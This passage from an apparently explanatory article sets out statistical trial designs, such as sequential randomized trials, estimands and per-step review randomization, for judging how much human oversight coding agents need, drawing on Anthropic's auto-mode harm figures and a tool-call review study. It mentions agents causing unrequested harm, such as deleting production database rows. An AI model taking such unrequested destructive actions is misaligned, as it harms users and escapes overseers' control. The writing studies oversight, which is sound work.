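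### How early success can mislead

Murphy's main argument for a single sequential trial is that a first treatment can have delayed effects, which appear only in combination with whatever follows. Two ordinary trials, one to find the best starting level and another to find out whether promotion helps, would be simpler but could miss these effects.

An example with invented numbers shows the problem. A deployment counts as a success if, by week 12, it has delivered its planned work and no serious defect has reached production.

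| | Start at level 2 | Start at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Pass at week 4 | 60% | 80% |
| Success after a pass, if it stays | 70% | 70% |
| Success after a pass, if it moves up | 90% | 55% |
| Success after a fail and a move down | 50% | 50% |
| **Success under the "stay" rule** | **62%** | **66%** |
| **Success under the "up" rule** | **74%** | **54%** |

The success rate for 2-up, for example, is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%.

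A team that chose the starting level by the week-4 check would pick level 3, where 80% of deployments pass. It would also pick level 3, by 66% to 62%, after a longer trial in which passing deployments stayed at their starting level. If the team then ran a second trial on promoting deployments that had passed at level 3, it would find that moving them to level 4 cuts success from 70% to 55%, and it would settle on 3-stay. But 2-up is the best rule by eight percentage points, and the team would miss it because neither trial moved a deployment from level 2 to level 3.

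Deployments that move from level 2 to level 3 do much better here than those that start and stay at level 3 (90% against 70%), even though both spend weeks 5 to 12 at level 3. One possible reason is that people who approve each consequential action for a month learn where the agent goes wrong, and write tests or standing instructions that keep working after the approvals stop. In later talks, Murphy describes this kind of effect as the first treatment laying the foundation for the second.

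Conversely, a month of loose oversight might produce an incident that makes a team refuse any later promotion, just as a burdensome treatment can leave patients unwilling to try the next one. A starting level can also be valuable because of the faults it reveals. If close review at level 2 exposes faults that would go unnoticed at level 3, fewer deployments will pass, but those that do will have been checked more thoroughly.

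Selection can produce such a pattern without any learning. Murphy demonstrates this with an invented example about alcohol dependence, in which patients start with either medication or behavioural therapy. Those who respond poorly then either switch to the other treatment or receive a stepped-up combination. Half the patients lead structured lives and half lead chaotic ones, but nobody records which. Poor responders with structured lives are abstinent on 30% of days after the step-up and 20% after switching. For those with chaotic lives, the figures are 10% and 15%. These figures do not depend on which treatment came first.

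Medication fails 30% of patients in both groups, so half of its poor responders have structured lives and half have chaotic ones. The step-up works better for these patients, with 20% of days abstinent, compared with 17.5% for switching. Therapy fails 10% of patients with structured lives and 50% of those with chaotic ones, so only one in six of its poor responders has a structured life. Switching works better for therapy's poor responders as a whole, with 15.8% of days abstinent, compared with 13.3% for the step-up. The best second treatment therefore depends on the first, even though the first does not change how any patient responds to the second.

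With agents, the hidden trait might be the quality of a team's own automated tests. Well-tested projects could make up a different share of the deployments that pass at level 2 than of those that pass at level 3, and promotion would then appear to work better after one starting level than after the other. A SMART can identify the best of its embedded rules whether learning or selection caused this difference, because it randomizes the second step separately within each starting group, but it cannot show which of the two was responsible.

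The sequential design matters less if the starting level has no lasting effect, because two ordinary trials would then reach the same answer more simply. Murphy described the question of when separate trials suffice as an open problem. There seems to be no direct evidence either way for agents, but it would be surprising if a team learned nothing from a month of reading an agent's proposed actions.

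### What selection could do to Anthropic's harm figures

Records from ordinary use cost less than any trial, and the most relevant example is Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions. It found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of manual sessions and 2.4% of auto-mode sessions. The sessions date from May and June 2026 and come from accounts whose holders had agreed to the use of their data. Anthropic had a model grade each session from 0 to 10 on the severity of any harm and on how explicitly the user had requested the action. "Serious" meant a severity of at least 7, the level of deleting rows from a production database. The gap persisted at every severity cut-off Anthropic tested, so the choice of 7 does not explain it.

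A difference in how often the safety systems flag sessions could explain the gap. Suppose each mode had a million sessions, 63 of which involved serious unrequested harm, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3% of those would be harmful. If they flagged 2,625 auto-mode sessions, the share would be 2.4%. The published gap would then appear even though the two modes were equally safe. If the systems instead flag harmless manual sessions more readily, auto mode's real advantage is larger than the figures suggest. Anthropic's announcement does not give the share of sessions flagged in each mode.

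Users' choice of mode is another source of selection bias. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A team that follows this advice does its most dangerous work in manual mode, so severe harm would tend to occur there even if human reviewers were as good as the classifier. Patients in intensive care similarly die more often than patients on other wards because they are sicker.

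The modes also differ in which commands get reviewed. In June 2026, about 43% of active command-line users had standing rules that let the agent run any Python or similar program without a prompt. Auto mode suspends these rules until the user returns to manual approval. Some of the harm in manual sessions may therefore have come from commands that nobody reviewed. If so, auto mode could still prevent that harm, but it would do so by suspending the rules rather than through the classifier catching more harmful actions than users do.

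Auto mode may well be safer, and the tester study supports this, but the production figures alone do not show how much safer it is. A randomized comparison would assign the mode at random and grade a random sample of all sessions in each group, flagged or not.

### When a simpler design is enough

A SMART is worth the added complexity only when more than one decision is open. An organization that has already narrowed its choice to two complete rules, such as 2-up and 3-up, can assign each deployment to one of them and compare the results. With 400 deployments, this two-arm trial would put 200 on each rule, whereas the example SMART has only 140 on 2-up and 120 on 3-up. *Adaptive vs Monthly Support for Weight-Loss Maintenance* (2025) used a two-arm design to compare telephone support on a fixed monthly schedule with support timed by an algorithm that estimates when someone is about to regain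 weight.

An organization could assign all four rules at the start. This would produce the same data as the SMART if nobody learned the second half of the assignment before week 4, but in practice people probably would. A team that knows its agent will move to level 4 if it passes the check might watch the agent more nervously or argue about the check. Making the second random assignment at week 4 avoids this problem.

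If the starting level is already settled, one randomization at week 4 is enough. In *An Adaptive Telephone Coaching Intervention* (Unick, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024), everyone used the same online weight-loss programme, and only people who had lost too little after a month were randomized to receive 0, 3 or 12 weeks of telephone coaching. Those who received coaching did better than those who received none. A company that starts all its agents at level 2 could likewise take only the agents that pass and randomize them to move up or stay.

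A staggered rollout suits an organization that has decided to change everyone's level but can't do it all at once. Teams still waiting serve as the comparison for teams that have changed. *Effectiveness of substance use disorder treatment as an alternative to imprisonment*, a large evaluation of a drug court programme, used people who had not yet entered treatment as its comparison group. It found less substance misuse and crime after people entered. The programme did not randomize the order of entry, so the result depends on assumptions about how people would have fared without treatment.

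Anthropic also staggered its change of default, starting with individual and team plans and moving to enterprise customers later. Those customers differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but a single company could easily randomize the order in which its own teams switch. The main drawback is that no comparison group remains once the last team has switched, and slow-developing problems may only be starting then. A new model released during the rollout would also make the results harder to interpret.

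An agent's main model, which decides what tools to call, is already routinely randomized among real users. Arena (2026), which ranks AI models by their performance in actual use, runs a leaderboard called Agent Arena. Users bring their own tasks, such as writing code or researching a subject, and Arena randomly assigns an agent configuration to each session. In principle, it can randomize the model, tools, instructions and surrounding software, but at launch it randomized only the main model.

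Arena then compares the average outcome under each model with the average under a baseline mix of models. The launch version used five signals:

- whether users marked the task a success
- whether they praised the work more than they complained
- whether they accepted the agent's response to a correction
- how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command
- whether it tried to call tools that do not exist

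In one week, the platform handled 160,480 tasks in about 128,000 sessions, far more than any trial of deployments could hope for.

Arena could in principle add the oversight level as another component and draw it at random for each session. That would show which level works better within a session, but not when an agent has earned promotion, because the draw does not depend on the agent's record with a particular team and the outcome is measured within the session. Arena found that after the first response, users took back control far more often than they delegated more, so an assigned oversight level would need to be enforced or users would soon replace it with their own. The launch signals measure whether the work went well, but none of them directly measures harm.

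| What remains undecided | Design that is enough |
|---|---|
| Which of two complete rules is better | Two-arm trial of whole rules |
| Whether deployments that pass should move up, with the start already settled | One randomization at week 4 |
| What a change of level does, when every team will get it | Staggered rollout in random order |
| Which level works better within a session | Randomization by session, as in Agent Arena |
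| Both the starting level and promotion, when one may affect the other | SMART |

A SMART needs an early result on which to base the second assignment, and *An Overview of Adaptive Designs* notes that the design is probably unsuitable where a disease or treatment takes a long time to assess. A four-week first stage is long enough to count reverted changes and blocked actions, but too short to catch a security hole that nobody notices until the following quarter. A longer first stage would help, but the model under test might then be obsolete before the trial ended.

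The winning rule would still have to pass Murphy's confirmatory step before general use. Weight-loss researchers are now taking that step. TrialX's *SMARTer Weight Loss Management* lists a three-arm trial that compares an optimized adaptive programme with an established fixed one and with self-guided weight loss. For agents, the equivalent would be a two-arm trial comparing the best embedded rule with whatever the organization does now.

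### Published trials of agent autonomy

No SMART of agent autonomy appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Companies have the users and software to run such trials and may have done so privately.

The closest published relative may be *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025), an experiment in which an agent wrote messages on participants' behalf. In one condition, participants had to approve or edit every message before the agent sent it. In another, the agent sent most messages itself but held back any that seemed to contain sensitive information until the participant approved. In the third, the agent sent everything itself and participants could only watch. These conditions resemble levels 2, 3 and 4 of the example trial, though level 3 blocks risky actions automatically instead of asking. The level of autonomy stayed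 fixed within each condition, so the experiment tested how people react to a given level but not when an agent should get more autonomy.

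## What the trial would estimate

The same SMART data can support different conclusions, depending on which deployments the researchers compare. Statisticians therefore specify the estimand, the exact quantity the trial sets out to estimate, before the trial starts. The estimand has to suit the decision at hand, because even a flawless calculation of the wrong quantity is little help. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the estimand from the estimator, the method of calculation, and the estimate, the resulting number.

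### Four estimands and the decisions they serve

Let a₁ be a deployment's starting level and a₂ the choice made if it passes the week-4 check, either "up" or "stay". R(a₁) is 1 if the deployment would pass after starting at a₁, and 0 if it would fail. Y(a₁, a₂) is its outcome at week 12 under those choices, so Y(2, up) is its outcome under the 2-up rule. If the deployment would fail, a₂ makes no difference, because it moves down either way.

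| Estimand | In symbols | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the starting level | E[Y(3, A₂)] − E[Y(2, A₂)], with A₂ drawn by coin flip | Where to start, if what follows a pass is still open |
| Effect of moving up after a pass | E[Y(a₁, up) − Y(a₁, stay)] among deployments with R(a₁) = 1 | Whether to promote a deployment that has just passed |
| Average outcome under each embedded rule | E[Y(a₁, a₂)] | Which complete rule to adopt |
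| Best rule given richer information | The rule d with the highest E[Y(d)], where d may use the team's traits and the agent's full record | Whether to treat passing deployments differently from one another |

In *Experimental Design and Primary Data Analysis Methods for Comparing Adaptive Interventions*, Nahum-Shani, Qian and colleagues explain these comparisons with a trial for children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each child started with either low-dose medication or a light behavioural programme. The researchers randomly assigned those who responded poorly to get more of the same treatment or to have the other one added. To compare the starting treatments, they average the outcomes of all the children who started with each one, whatever treatment followed. They include the children who responded well early because they may get worse later.

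In the agent trial, this average depends on the odds of the second coin flip. The invented success rates in the earlier example were 74% for 2-up, 62% for 2-stay, 66% for 3-stay and 54% for 3-up. With even odds of promotion, starting at level 2 averages 68% and starting at level 3 averages 60%. If only one passing deployment in ten were promoted, the averages would be 63.2% and 64.8%, and level 3 would look better. A company that rarely promotes its agents could therefore choose the wrong starting level if it relied on the trial's even-odds comparison.

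An estimate of the effect of promotion can mislead in a similar way if it pools the starting levels. Nahum-Shani and colleagues pool participants from both starting treatments to compare the second-stage options. In the agent example, promotion raises the success rate by 20 percentage points for deployments that start at level 2 and lowers it by 15 for those that start at level 3. With 400 deployments, pooling gives 98 successes among the 140 that moved up and 98 among the 140 that stayed, so the pooled effect is zero. The trial should therefore estimate the effect of promotion separately for each starting level.

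An organization that wants to adopt one of the four complete rules as written needs to know the average outcome under that rule. Norwood, Davidian and Laber (2024), in *Adaptive Randomization Methods for Sequential Multiple Assignment Randomized Trials*, call this average the rule's value. It includes both the deployments that pass and those that fail, in the proportions that the starting level produces.

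A finer rule could use more information than whether a deployment passed or failed. A secondary analysis of the ADHD trial suggested that poor responders who had not kept to their first treatment did better when the other treatment was added than when they got more of the first. An agent's record might likewise show which passing deployments are ready for promotion.

### The assumptions behind the estimates

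Potential outcomes are hypothetical, so the researchers need assumptions that connect them to the data. Let A₁ and A₂ be the assignments a deployment received, R and Y its observed check result and outcome, and H₁ and H₂ everything recorded before each assignment. The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of".

- Consistency means that a deployment's observed results are its potential results under the assignments it received. If A₁ = a₁, then R = R(a₁); if also A₂ = a₂, then Y = Y(a₁, a₂).
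- Sequential exchangeability means that, given the record so far, each assignment is unrelated to how the deployment would turn out: {R(a₁), Y(a₁, a₂)} ⊥ A₁ | H₁, and Y(a₁, a₂) ⊥ A₂ | H₂.
- Positivity means that every option the trial allows for a given record has some chance of occurring: P(A₁ = a₁ | H₁) > 0 and P(A₂ = a₂ | H₂) > 0.

Random assignment with fixed odds guarantees sequential exchangeability and positivity. Ordinary company records guarantee neither.

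Positivity applies only to the options the trial allows. If supervisors can block a promotion on safety grounds before the coin flip, blocked deployments have only one option, and the trial estimates the effect of the rule "move up after a pass unless a supervisor objects".

Consistency is harder to satisfy, because randomization does not guarantee it. Norwood and colleagues also assume that no treatment has multiple versions. Level 2 with an attentive reviewer is a different version from level 2 with a reviewer who approves everything. If a trial includes both, it estimates the effect of level 2 for its own mix of teams, and the result may not apply to a company with better or worse reviewers. The usual assumptions also require that one deployment's level doesn't affect another's outcome, which may be false if deployments share an agent or staff.

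### Weighting the deployments that followed a rule

Suppose the researchers score each deployment from 0 to 100 at week 12, and 100 deployments start at level 2. Forty fail, move down to level 1 and average 50. Sixty pass. Of these, 30 move up and average 80, and the other 30 stay at level 2 and average 70. The effect of promotion is 80 − 70, or 10 points.

If all 100 had followed 2-up, all 60 passing deployments would have moved up. The rule's average is therefore 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 50 = 68. An analyst who simply averages the 70 deployments that followed 2-up gets a different answer:

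(40 × 50 + 30 × 80) / 70 = 62.9

This is too low because only half the passing deployments followed the rule. Failing deployments therefore make up 57% of the 70, compared with 40% of those that started at level 2.

Inverse probability weighting corrects the imbalance by weighting each deployment by the inverse of its chance of receiving the assignments it got. A failing deployment faced one coin flip, so its chance was 1/2 and its weight is 2. A passing deployment faced two coin flips, so its chance was 1/4 and its weight is 4.

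| Deployments that followed 2-up | Number | Mean score | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed and moved down | 40 | 50 | 2 | 80 |
| Passed and moved up | 30 | 80 | 4 | 120 |

The weighted average is (80 × 50 + 120 × 80) / 200 = 68. The weights restore the proportions of 40% failing and 60% passing, with each promoted deployment also representing one that stayed. Only the ratio between the weights matters here, so weights of 1 and 2 would give the same average.

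Ghosh and colleagues give a general formula for this. Adapted to a trial that randomizes passing deployments again, the estimated average for rule d is

Ȳ(d) = Σ WᵢYᵢ / Σ Wᵢ, where Wᵢ = Iᵢ(d) / (π₁ × π₂^Rᵢ).

Iᵢ(d) is 1 if deployment i followed rule d and 0 if not, π₁ is the probability of its starting level, and π₂ is the probability of its second assignment. The exponent Rᵢ removes π₂ for deployments that failed. If the trial promoted only one in three passing deployments, those promoted would have a weight of 6 and those not promoted a weight of 3.

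Leaving out the weights can change which rule appears better. Suppose another 100 deployments start at level 3. Ten fail and average 50. Of the 90 that pass, 45 move up and average 68. The weighted average for 3-up is 0.9 × 68 + 0.1 × 50 = 66.2, which is below the 68 for 2-up. The unweighted averages are 64.7 for 3-up and 62.9 for 2-up, so 3-up wrongly appears better. The error is larger for 2-up because more of its deployments fail.

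In the ADHD trial, good responders were overrepresented instead, because the researchers randomized poor responders again. A recent weight-loss trial, *Adaptive dietary and exercise strategies for weight loss in Adults with Prediabetes*, used weights of 2 and 4 for the same reason.

Nahum-Shani and colleagues estimate all four averages in one regression by entering each participant who fits two rules twice, once under each rule. They use robust standard errors to account for the repeated rows and for chance variation in the response rate. The regression can include information from before the trial, such as a team's experience, to make the estimates more precise. But adding the agent's record from the first four weeks could bias the comparison, because the starting level may have affected that record.

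The same deployments can illustrate a finer rule. Suppose half the passing deployments work on projects with thorough automated tests. Those deployments average 95 if they move up and 68 if they stay. The other half average 65 if they move up and 72 if they stay. A rule that promotes only passing deployments with thorough tests would average 0.3 × 95 + 0.3 × 72 + 0.4 × 50 = 70.1, about two points better than 2-up. If promotion helped both halves by different amounts, the rule should still promote both.

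Ghosh and colleagues mention Q-learning as one method for finding such rules. It works backwards, first estimating the best choice at week 4 for each kind of record, and then the best starting level if that choice follows. In this example, each average would come from about 15 deployments. A researcher who tried twenty project traits would probably find one that seemed to matter by chance, so the rule that came out best would need to be tested in a new trial.

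### Emergency stops, mode switches and model updates

Some deployments will not run as planned for the full twelve weeks. Medical researchers share a vocabulary for such interruptions, which comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), a body that writes shared guidelines for medicine regulators. ICH's *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), builds an estimand from four attributes: the treatments compared, the population, the variable measured on each participant and a summary for the whole population. The estimand must also account for intercurrent events, which happen after treatment starts and either change what the outcome means or prevent it from existing. Kahan and colleagues count the handling of these events as a fifth attribute. Researchers have begun to apply the guideline outside drug trials, although *Using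 the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* describes it as underused for internet-based health programmes.

For the agent trial, a full estimand might be the difference between 2-up and 3-up in the proportion of successful deployments at week 12, among teams new to coding agents. It would include deployments whatever modes their users switch to, and count any emergency stop as a failure. A demotion after a failed check is part of the rule, so it is not an interruption. Lost logs are missing data rather than interruptions. The analysis must deal with them, but they do not change what the trial estimates.

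ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events. Applied to an emergency stop in week 6, they lead to quite different estimands:

| Strategy | Outcome or comparison used |
|---|---|
| Treatment policy | The result at week 12, whatever the stop did to it |
| Composite variable | The stop itself counts as a bad outcome |
| Hypothetical | The result if the stop had not happened |
| While on treatment | Only the work and defects before week 6 |
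| Principal stratum | Only deployments that would need no stop under either rule |

The composite strategy is the most natural for an emergency stop, but someone must decide what score a stop receives. Suppose three of the 30 deployments promoted under 2-up were stopped, but people finished the work and those three deployments still averaged 60 at week 12. Using those scores leaves the rule's average at 68, while scoring each stop as 0 lowers it to 64.4. Kahan and colleagues point out that each choice of value defines a different estimand.

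Counting only what happened before the stop could make a level that led to early stops seem safer than it was. An agent stopped two weeks after reaching level 4 has had two weeks to cause defects, while an agent that stays at level 3 has had eight. The principal stratum, the deployments that would never need a stop, is of little practical use because nobody can identify them in advance. But a manager can tell at week 4, when the decision about promotion arises, which deployments have passed.

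Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, argue that researchers should first write out the full treatment strategy, including when to stop or switch, instead of starting from a list of interruptions. If the strategy says to stop a drug when it causes serious side effects, a patient who stops for that reason has followed it, but one who stops because he dislikes his doctor has not. They also criticize "while on treatment" because it describes what to do with the data and leaves the estimand undefined.

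This approach suits staged autonomy well, because the trial already compares written strategies. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) similarly contrasts sorting participants by such events after data collection with tailoring treatment in advance. Each rule in the agent trial could include the line "if the agent tries to delete production data, suspend it for two days and restart it at level 1". An agent suspended for that reason would still be following its rule, unlike one that a manager switched off to save money. The outcome would still need a value for the days of lost work, so ICH's composite strategy remains useful alongside the written rule.

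Users may also switch out of their assigned mode, which shrinks the measured difference between groups. Suppose that keeping to level 3 instead of level 2 would raise scores by 10 points, but 40% of the teams assigned to level 2 turn on auto mode on the first day and gain the full benefit. The assigned groups then differ by only 6 points. This correctly estimates the effect of assignment, which is relevant to a company that can recommend a level but not enforce it. The 10 points are the per-protocol effect, the difference if every team had kept to its assigned rule, which is relevant to a company whose administrators can lock the setting.

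Comparing only the teams that complied would undo the randomization, so it would not give the per-protocol effect. Hernán and colleagues describe a better method, which stops counting participants when they depart from their strategy and gives more weight to similar participants who keep to it. This works only if the researchers have recorded the reasons for switching that also affect the outcome. A company that intends to lock the setting in practice could avoid much of this difficulty by locking it during the trial.

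ICH warns that switching is a particular problem in trials meant to show that one treatment is not much worse than another. Switching makes the groups more alike, which could hide how much more dangerous level 3 is than level 2 done properly.

If the company would accept model updates in normal use, an update in week 7 is best treated as part of the setting. ICH describes a similar case, in which a drug is given on top of a background therapy that doctors adjust as needed, and changes to that therapy are part of the treatment. Likewise, the trial can compare rules for "the agent, with the vendor's updates". If every deployment starts on the same day, the update reaches all four rules at the same point, although it may help one level more than another.

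The hypothetical alternative is to estimate the effect if the model had stayed the same. Kahan and colleagues say that researchers should specify how the imagined situation would come about, which is easy here if the vendor lets customers keep an old version. But the result would apply to a model that the company may be about to retire. A company that distrusts new models could instead change the rule to require a new four-week check after every major update.

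### Useful work and harm

The example trial records only success or failure, which is convenient but treats a late feature and a deleted customer database as equally bad. Any single outcome that combines benefit and harm assigns weights to them, whether or not anyone chose those weights deliberately.

The alternative is to estimate useful work and harm separately for each rule. If one rule produces more work and fewer defects, the organization doesn't need to weigh them against each other. Otherwise, it has to decide how much work a serious defect cancels out. Suppose the trial produced these averages:

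| Per deployment | 2-up | 3-up |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted tasks | 40 | 46 |
| Serious defects | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Combined score if a defect cancels 20 tasks | 38 | 41 |
| Combined score if a defect cancels 100 tasks | 30 | 21 |

The combined score is tasks − w × defects, where w is the number of tasks that one defect cancels out. The two rules tie at w = 40, since 3-up gains 6 tasks for every 0.15 extra defects. 3-up therefore scores higher at w = 20, and 2-up at w = 100. Reporting the break-even value lets a games company and a medical software company draw different conclusions from the same trial. The researchers should still fix their main value of w before seeing the data, so that they can't pick one that favours the rule they prefer.

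Another way to make the trade is to set a non-inferiority margin, the largest worsening that people agree in advance to accept in return for another benefit. The margin in the weight-loss trial was 2.5 kg, which Ghosh and colleagues set at half the difference between similar approaches in earlier research. For agents, a company might accept up to 0.05 extra serious defects per deployment in return for faster work. The true difference in the table is 0.15, which would rule out 3-up. This margin limits the harm but does not account for how much extra work the company gets, so 3-up would fail even if it delivered a thousand more tasks.

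Kahan and colleagues describe a surgical trial that counted the days each patient was alive and out of hospital within a 90-day period. Death and a long hospital stay both lower the count, in a unit people understand. An agent trial could count the working days on which the agent was running and no serious defect was awaiting repair. Stopping the agent early could not raise this count by leaving less time for defects. But a day of trivial work would count as much as a day of valuable work, and a harm that nobody could repair would need a separate penalty.

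### Supervisors change with experience

People may supervise an agent differently in week 12 than in week 1, so an estimand must state how much experience they have with the agent. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 trials in which an algorithm makes a recommendation and a person decides, as when software helps a doctor with a diagnosis. Only 51 of the trials dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use of the algorithm.

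They define four effects, which carry over to agents if the automated check at level 3 takes the place of the algorithm's advice. Suppose researchers plant errors in week 12 and record the share that each group of teams stops:

| Team's history | Planted errors stopped in week 12 |
|---|---|
| Level 2 throughout | 60% |
| Level 2 for eleven weeks, then level 3 | 80% |
| Level 3 throughout | 70% |
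| Level 3 for eleven weeks, then level 2 | 45% |

The immediate effect is the change when a team first moves to level 3, here a gain of 20 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference between long use of level 3 and first use, here a loss of 10 points. These add up to the global effect, a gain of 10 points from using level 3 throughout instead of level 2. The skilling effect compares teams that return to level 2 with teams that never left it. Its value of −15 points means that the reviewers became worse at the job while they relied on the check.

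Loss of reviewer skill matters for any rule that demotes agents. A company may assume it can safely return to human approval after something goes wrong at level 3, but it would then depend on reviewers who are out of practice. In the example trial, the average outcome under each rule that starts at level 3 includes any loss of skill over the first four weeks, but the trial would not measure what happens if an agent first fails after a year.

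A benefit can fade because people trust the algorithm too much or because they ignore it. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews to find out which. If the immediate effect is harmful but the habituation effect is positive, they suggest practice sessions before people use the algorithm for real decisions.

They propose a stepped double wedge design to estimate all four effects. It randomly assigns people to use the algorithm always, never, from a certain date onward or until a certain date. The more common approach randomizes each decision separately, so people's earlier experience with the algorithm affects both sides of the comparison. In one of their models, people follow the algorithm more readily the more they have used it. If the algorithm is right 90% of the time and long use makes people 20 percentage points more likely to agree with it, a long trial that flips a fair coin for each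 decision would understate the overall benefit by 8 percentage points.

The double wedge avoids this bias but needs many people. In the paper's simulations of the same model, it needed about 175 decision-makers to give a smaller overall error than randomizing each decision when experience had a strong effect, and about 3,700 when the effect was weak. Few companies could enrol thousands of supervisors in a trial of one coding agent.

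Wang and Baiocchi also assume that the algorithm stays fixed. A coding agent may receive a new model or accumulate instructions from its team, so a change between week 1 and week 12 could come from the agent as well as its supervisors. Keeping the model and instructions fixed for some deployments would help separate these causes, though their supervisors would be learning to work with an agent that other teams no longer use.

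## Randomizing review inside a single task

The example trial randomizes each deployment at most twice in twelve weeks, although the agent may take thousands of actions in that time. Many practical questions about oversight concern those individual actions, such as whether approving release commands prevents more failures than approving file searches. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) flip a coin at each eligible step of an agent's task to decide whether a reviewer checks that step. Their study appears to come closer to a SMART in its use of repeated randomization than any other published study of agent oversight, although it has no promotions or demotions and each run ends with the task.

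### Micro-randomized trials

A micro-randomized trial randomizes an intervention many times for each participant. Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues proposed the design in *Micro-Randomized Trials* for phone apps that prompt people at well-chosen moments. Their example is HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking. Five times a day for 42 days, the app randomizes whether to send a suggestion, which gives 210 decision points per person. Researchers can then compare each person's prompted moments with the same person's unprompted ones, so the design needs fewer participants than a trial that randomizes each person once.

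Some moments are ineligible for randomization. HeartSteps never sends a suggestion when the phone's sensors indicate that the person may be driving. Qian, Walton and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Micro-Randomized Trial for Developing Digital Interventions* that the trial therefore provides no evidence about prompting drivers. Similarly, a team that always reviews database deletions can't learn from such a trial whether those reviews help.

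Sawarni and colleagues randomize repeatedly within a single task done by an agent, instead of over weeks with a person. One of their test environments is τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers of an online shop. When the agent proposes a tool call, such as cancelling an order, the software holds the call and chooses at random, with equal odds, whether to run it directly or send it to a second model, GPT-6 Luna, for review. Luna reads the shop's policy, the conversation and the proposed call. It can approve the call, replace it with another or suggest a question for the customer. The agent then continues, and the software randomizes again at its next proposal. When the task ends, the benchmark scores it as a success or a failure.

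### Three effects of a review

The value of a review depends on later reviews. For example, in a hypothetical coding task, an agent proposes a database change and then a release command, and a reviewer may check either.

| Steps reviewed | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|
| Neither | 50% |
| Database change only | 70% |
| Release command only | 65% |
| Both | 75% |

Sawarni and colleagues define three quantities, which all differ here:

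- **The effect of one review when later reviews stay random.** If a fair coin decides whether anyone reviews the release command, tasks succeed 72.5% of the time after a review of the database change and 57.5% of the time without one. The effect is 15 percentage points.
- **The effect of one review when no later review follows.** This is 70% − 50%, or 20 points.
- **The gain from a whole review policy, compared with never reviewing.** A policy of reviewing both steps gains 75% − 50%, or 25 points.

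Adding up the effects of separate reviews would give the wrong gain for a policy that combines them. Reviewing only the database change adds 20 points and reviewing only the release command adds 15, but reviewing both adds 25 instead of 35 because the two reviews prevent some of the same failures.

In symbols, let h be everything recorded before a step, and let π be the policy for later reviews. Y(1; π) is the task's outcome if a reviewer checks this step and later reviews follow π, and Y(0; π) is the outcome if nobody checks it. The effect of one review, which Sawarni and colleagues call a blip, is

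b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | H = h].

The first two quantities differ only in π, which is the trial's coin flips in one and "never review" in the other. To report the effect for one type of call, the researchers average b over every such call in the randomized runs, so a task with ten order lookups counts ten times. The policy gain is V(π_G) − V(π₀), where V is the average outcome under a policy, π_G reviews every call of type G and π₀ reviews none. It resembles the example trial's comparison of whole staged rules, but within one task.

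The effect with random later reviews also depends on how often the trial reviews later actions. If the trial reviewed nine in ten release commands, the effect of reviewing the database change would fall from 15 points to 11. Qian (2025), in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, derives a similar result for phone prompts that tire people. If each prompt does less good when another follows, a trial that prompts more often will measure a smaller effect per prompt. The effect with no later review is therefore more relevant to a company that expects to review very few actions.

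### Which effects need a model

Randomization is enough to estimate the effect of one review when later reviews stay random. An analyst can compare the runs in which a reviewer checked a given step with those in which nobody did. Sawarni and colleagues make this comparison more precise with augmented inverse probability weighting. They first predict the outcome with and without review (m₁ and m₀) from the record so far, and then compute a score for each step:

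m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e).

A is 1 if the step was reviewed and 0 if not, Y is the task's outcome, and e is the chance of review, here one half. The average score estimates the effect of review. Poor predictions make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, because the researchers set e.

The coin flips also identify the other two quantities in principle, since some runs happen to follow any given policy, but those runs can be extremely rare. If a task has twelve eligible steps, only one run in 2,048 has no review after the first step, so 2,280 runs would include about one such run.

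Sawarni and colleagues therefore use a structural nested mean model, which assumes a formula for the effect of each review. For the shop, the formula has 24 inputs, including the proposed tool, whether an earlier call failed and whether an earlier review changed a call. The weights on these inputs differ between four phases of the task. The analyst uses the formula to remove the effects of later reviews from each outcome, then compares reviewed steps with unreviewed ones.

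In the coding task, reviewing the release command adds 5 points if someone has already reviewed the database change and 15 if not. Each later review happens half the time, so the analyst corrects for this by subtracting 2.5 points from 72.5% and 7.5 from 57.5%. This leaves 70% and 50%, which gives the correct effect of 20 points. If the formula wrongly assumed that reviewing the release command always adds 10 points, the analyst would subtract 5 from both and get an effect of 15. More runs would make that estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

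Qian avoids such models for phone trials because modeling hundreds of decision points requires either too many parameters or implausible assumptions. Tasks in the shop have far fewer decision points, but the formula still needs checking.

### Results from the shop

Sawarni and colleagues ran 228 shop tasks ten times with each of two agents, for 2,280 randomized runs per agent. With GPT-5 nano, review increased the success rate for both calls that read data and calls that changed it. The benefit was clear for order cancellations and item changes, but the confidence interval for payment changes included zero. With Claude Haiku 5.5, reviewing read calls had almost no effect on average, but reviewing lookups of account details did help. A team that looked only at the average might have stopped reviewing read calls altogether.

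The researchers also checked their model against direct runs. They ran nine policies 456 times each with the GPT-5 nano agent. Each policy reviewed every call of one type and no others. The modeled and direct estimates both showed a gain for all nine policies, and for each policy the two 95% intervals overlapped. Eight of the nine direct estimates fell inside the model's interval.

This is good agreement. If both methods were unbiased and equally precise, about 83% of the direct estimates, or seven or eight of the nine, should fall inside the model's intervals. But all nine model estimates come from the same 2,280 runs, so they aren't independent checks, and the comparison covers only one agent in one environment. The randomized design took fewer runs than the 4,104 needed to test the nine policies directly, and its runs could also be used to evaluate other policies.

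### Timestamps and tampered tests

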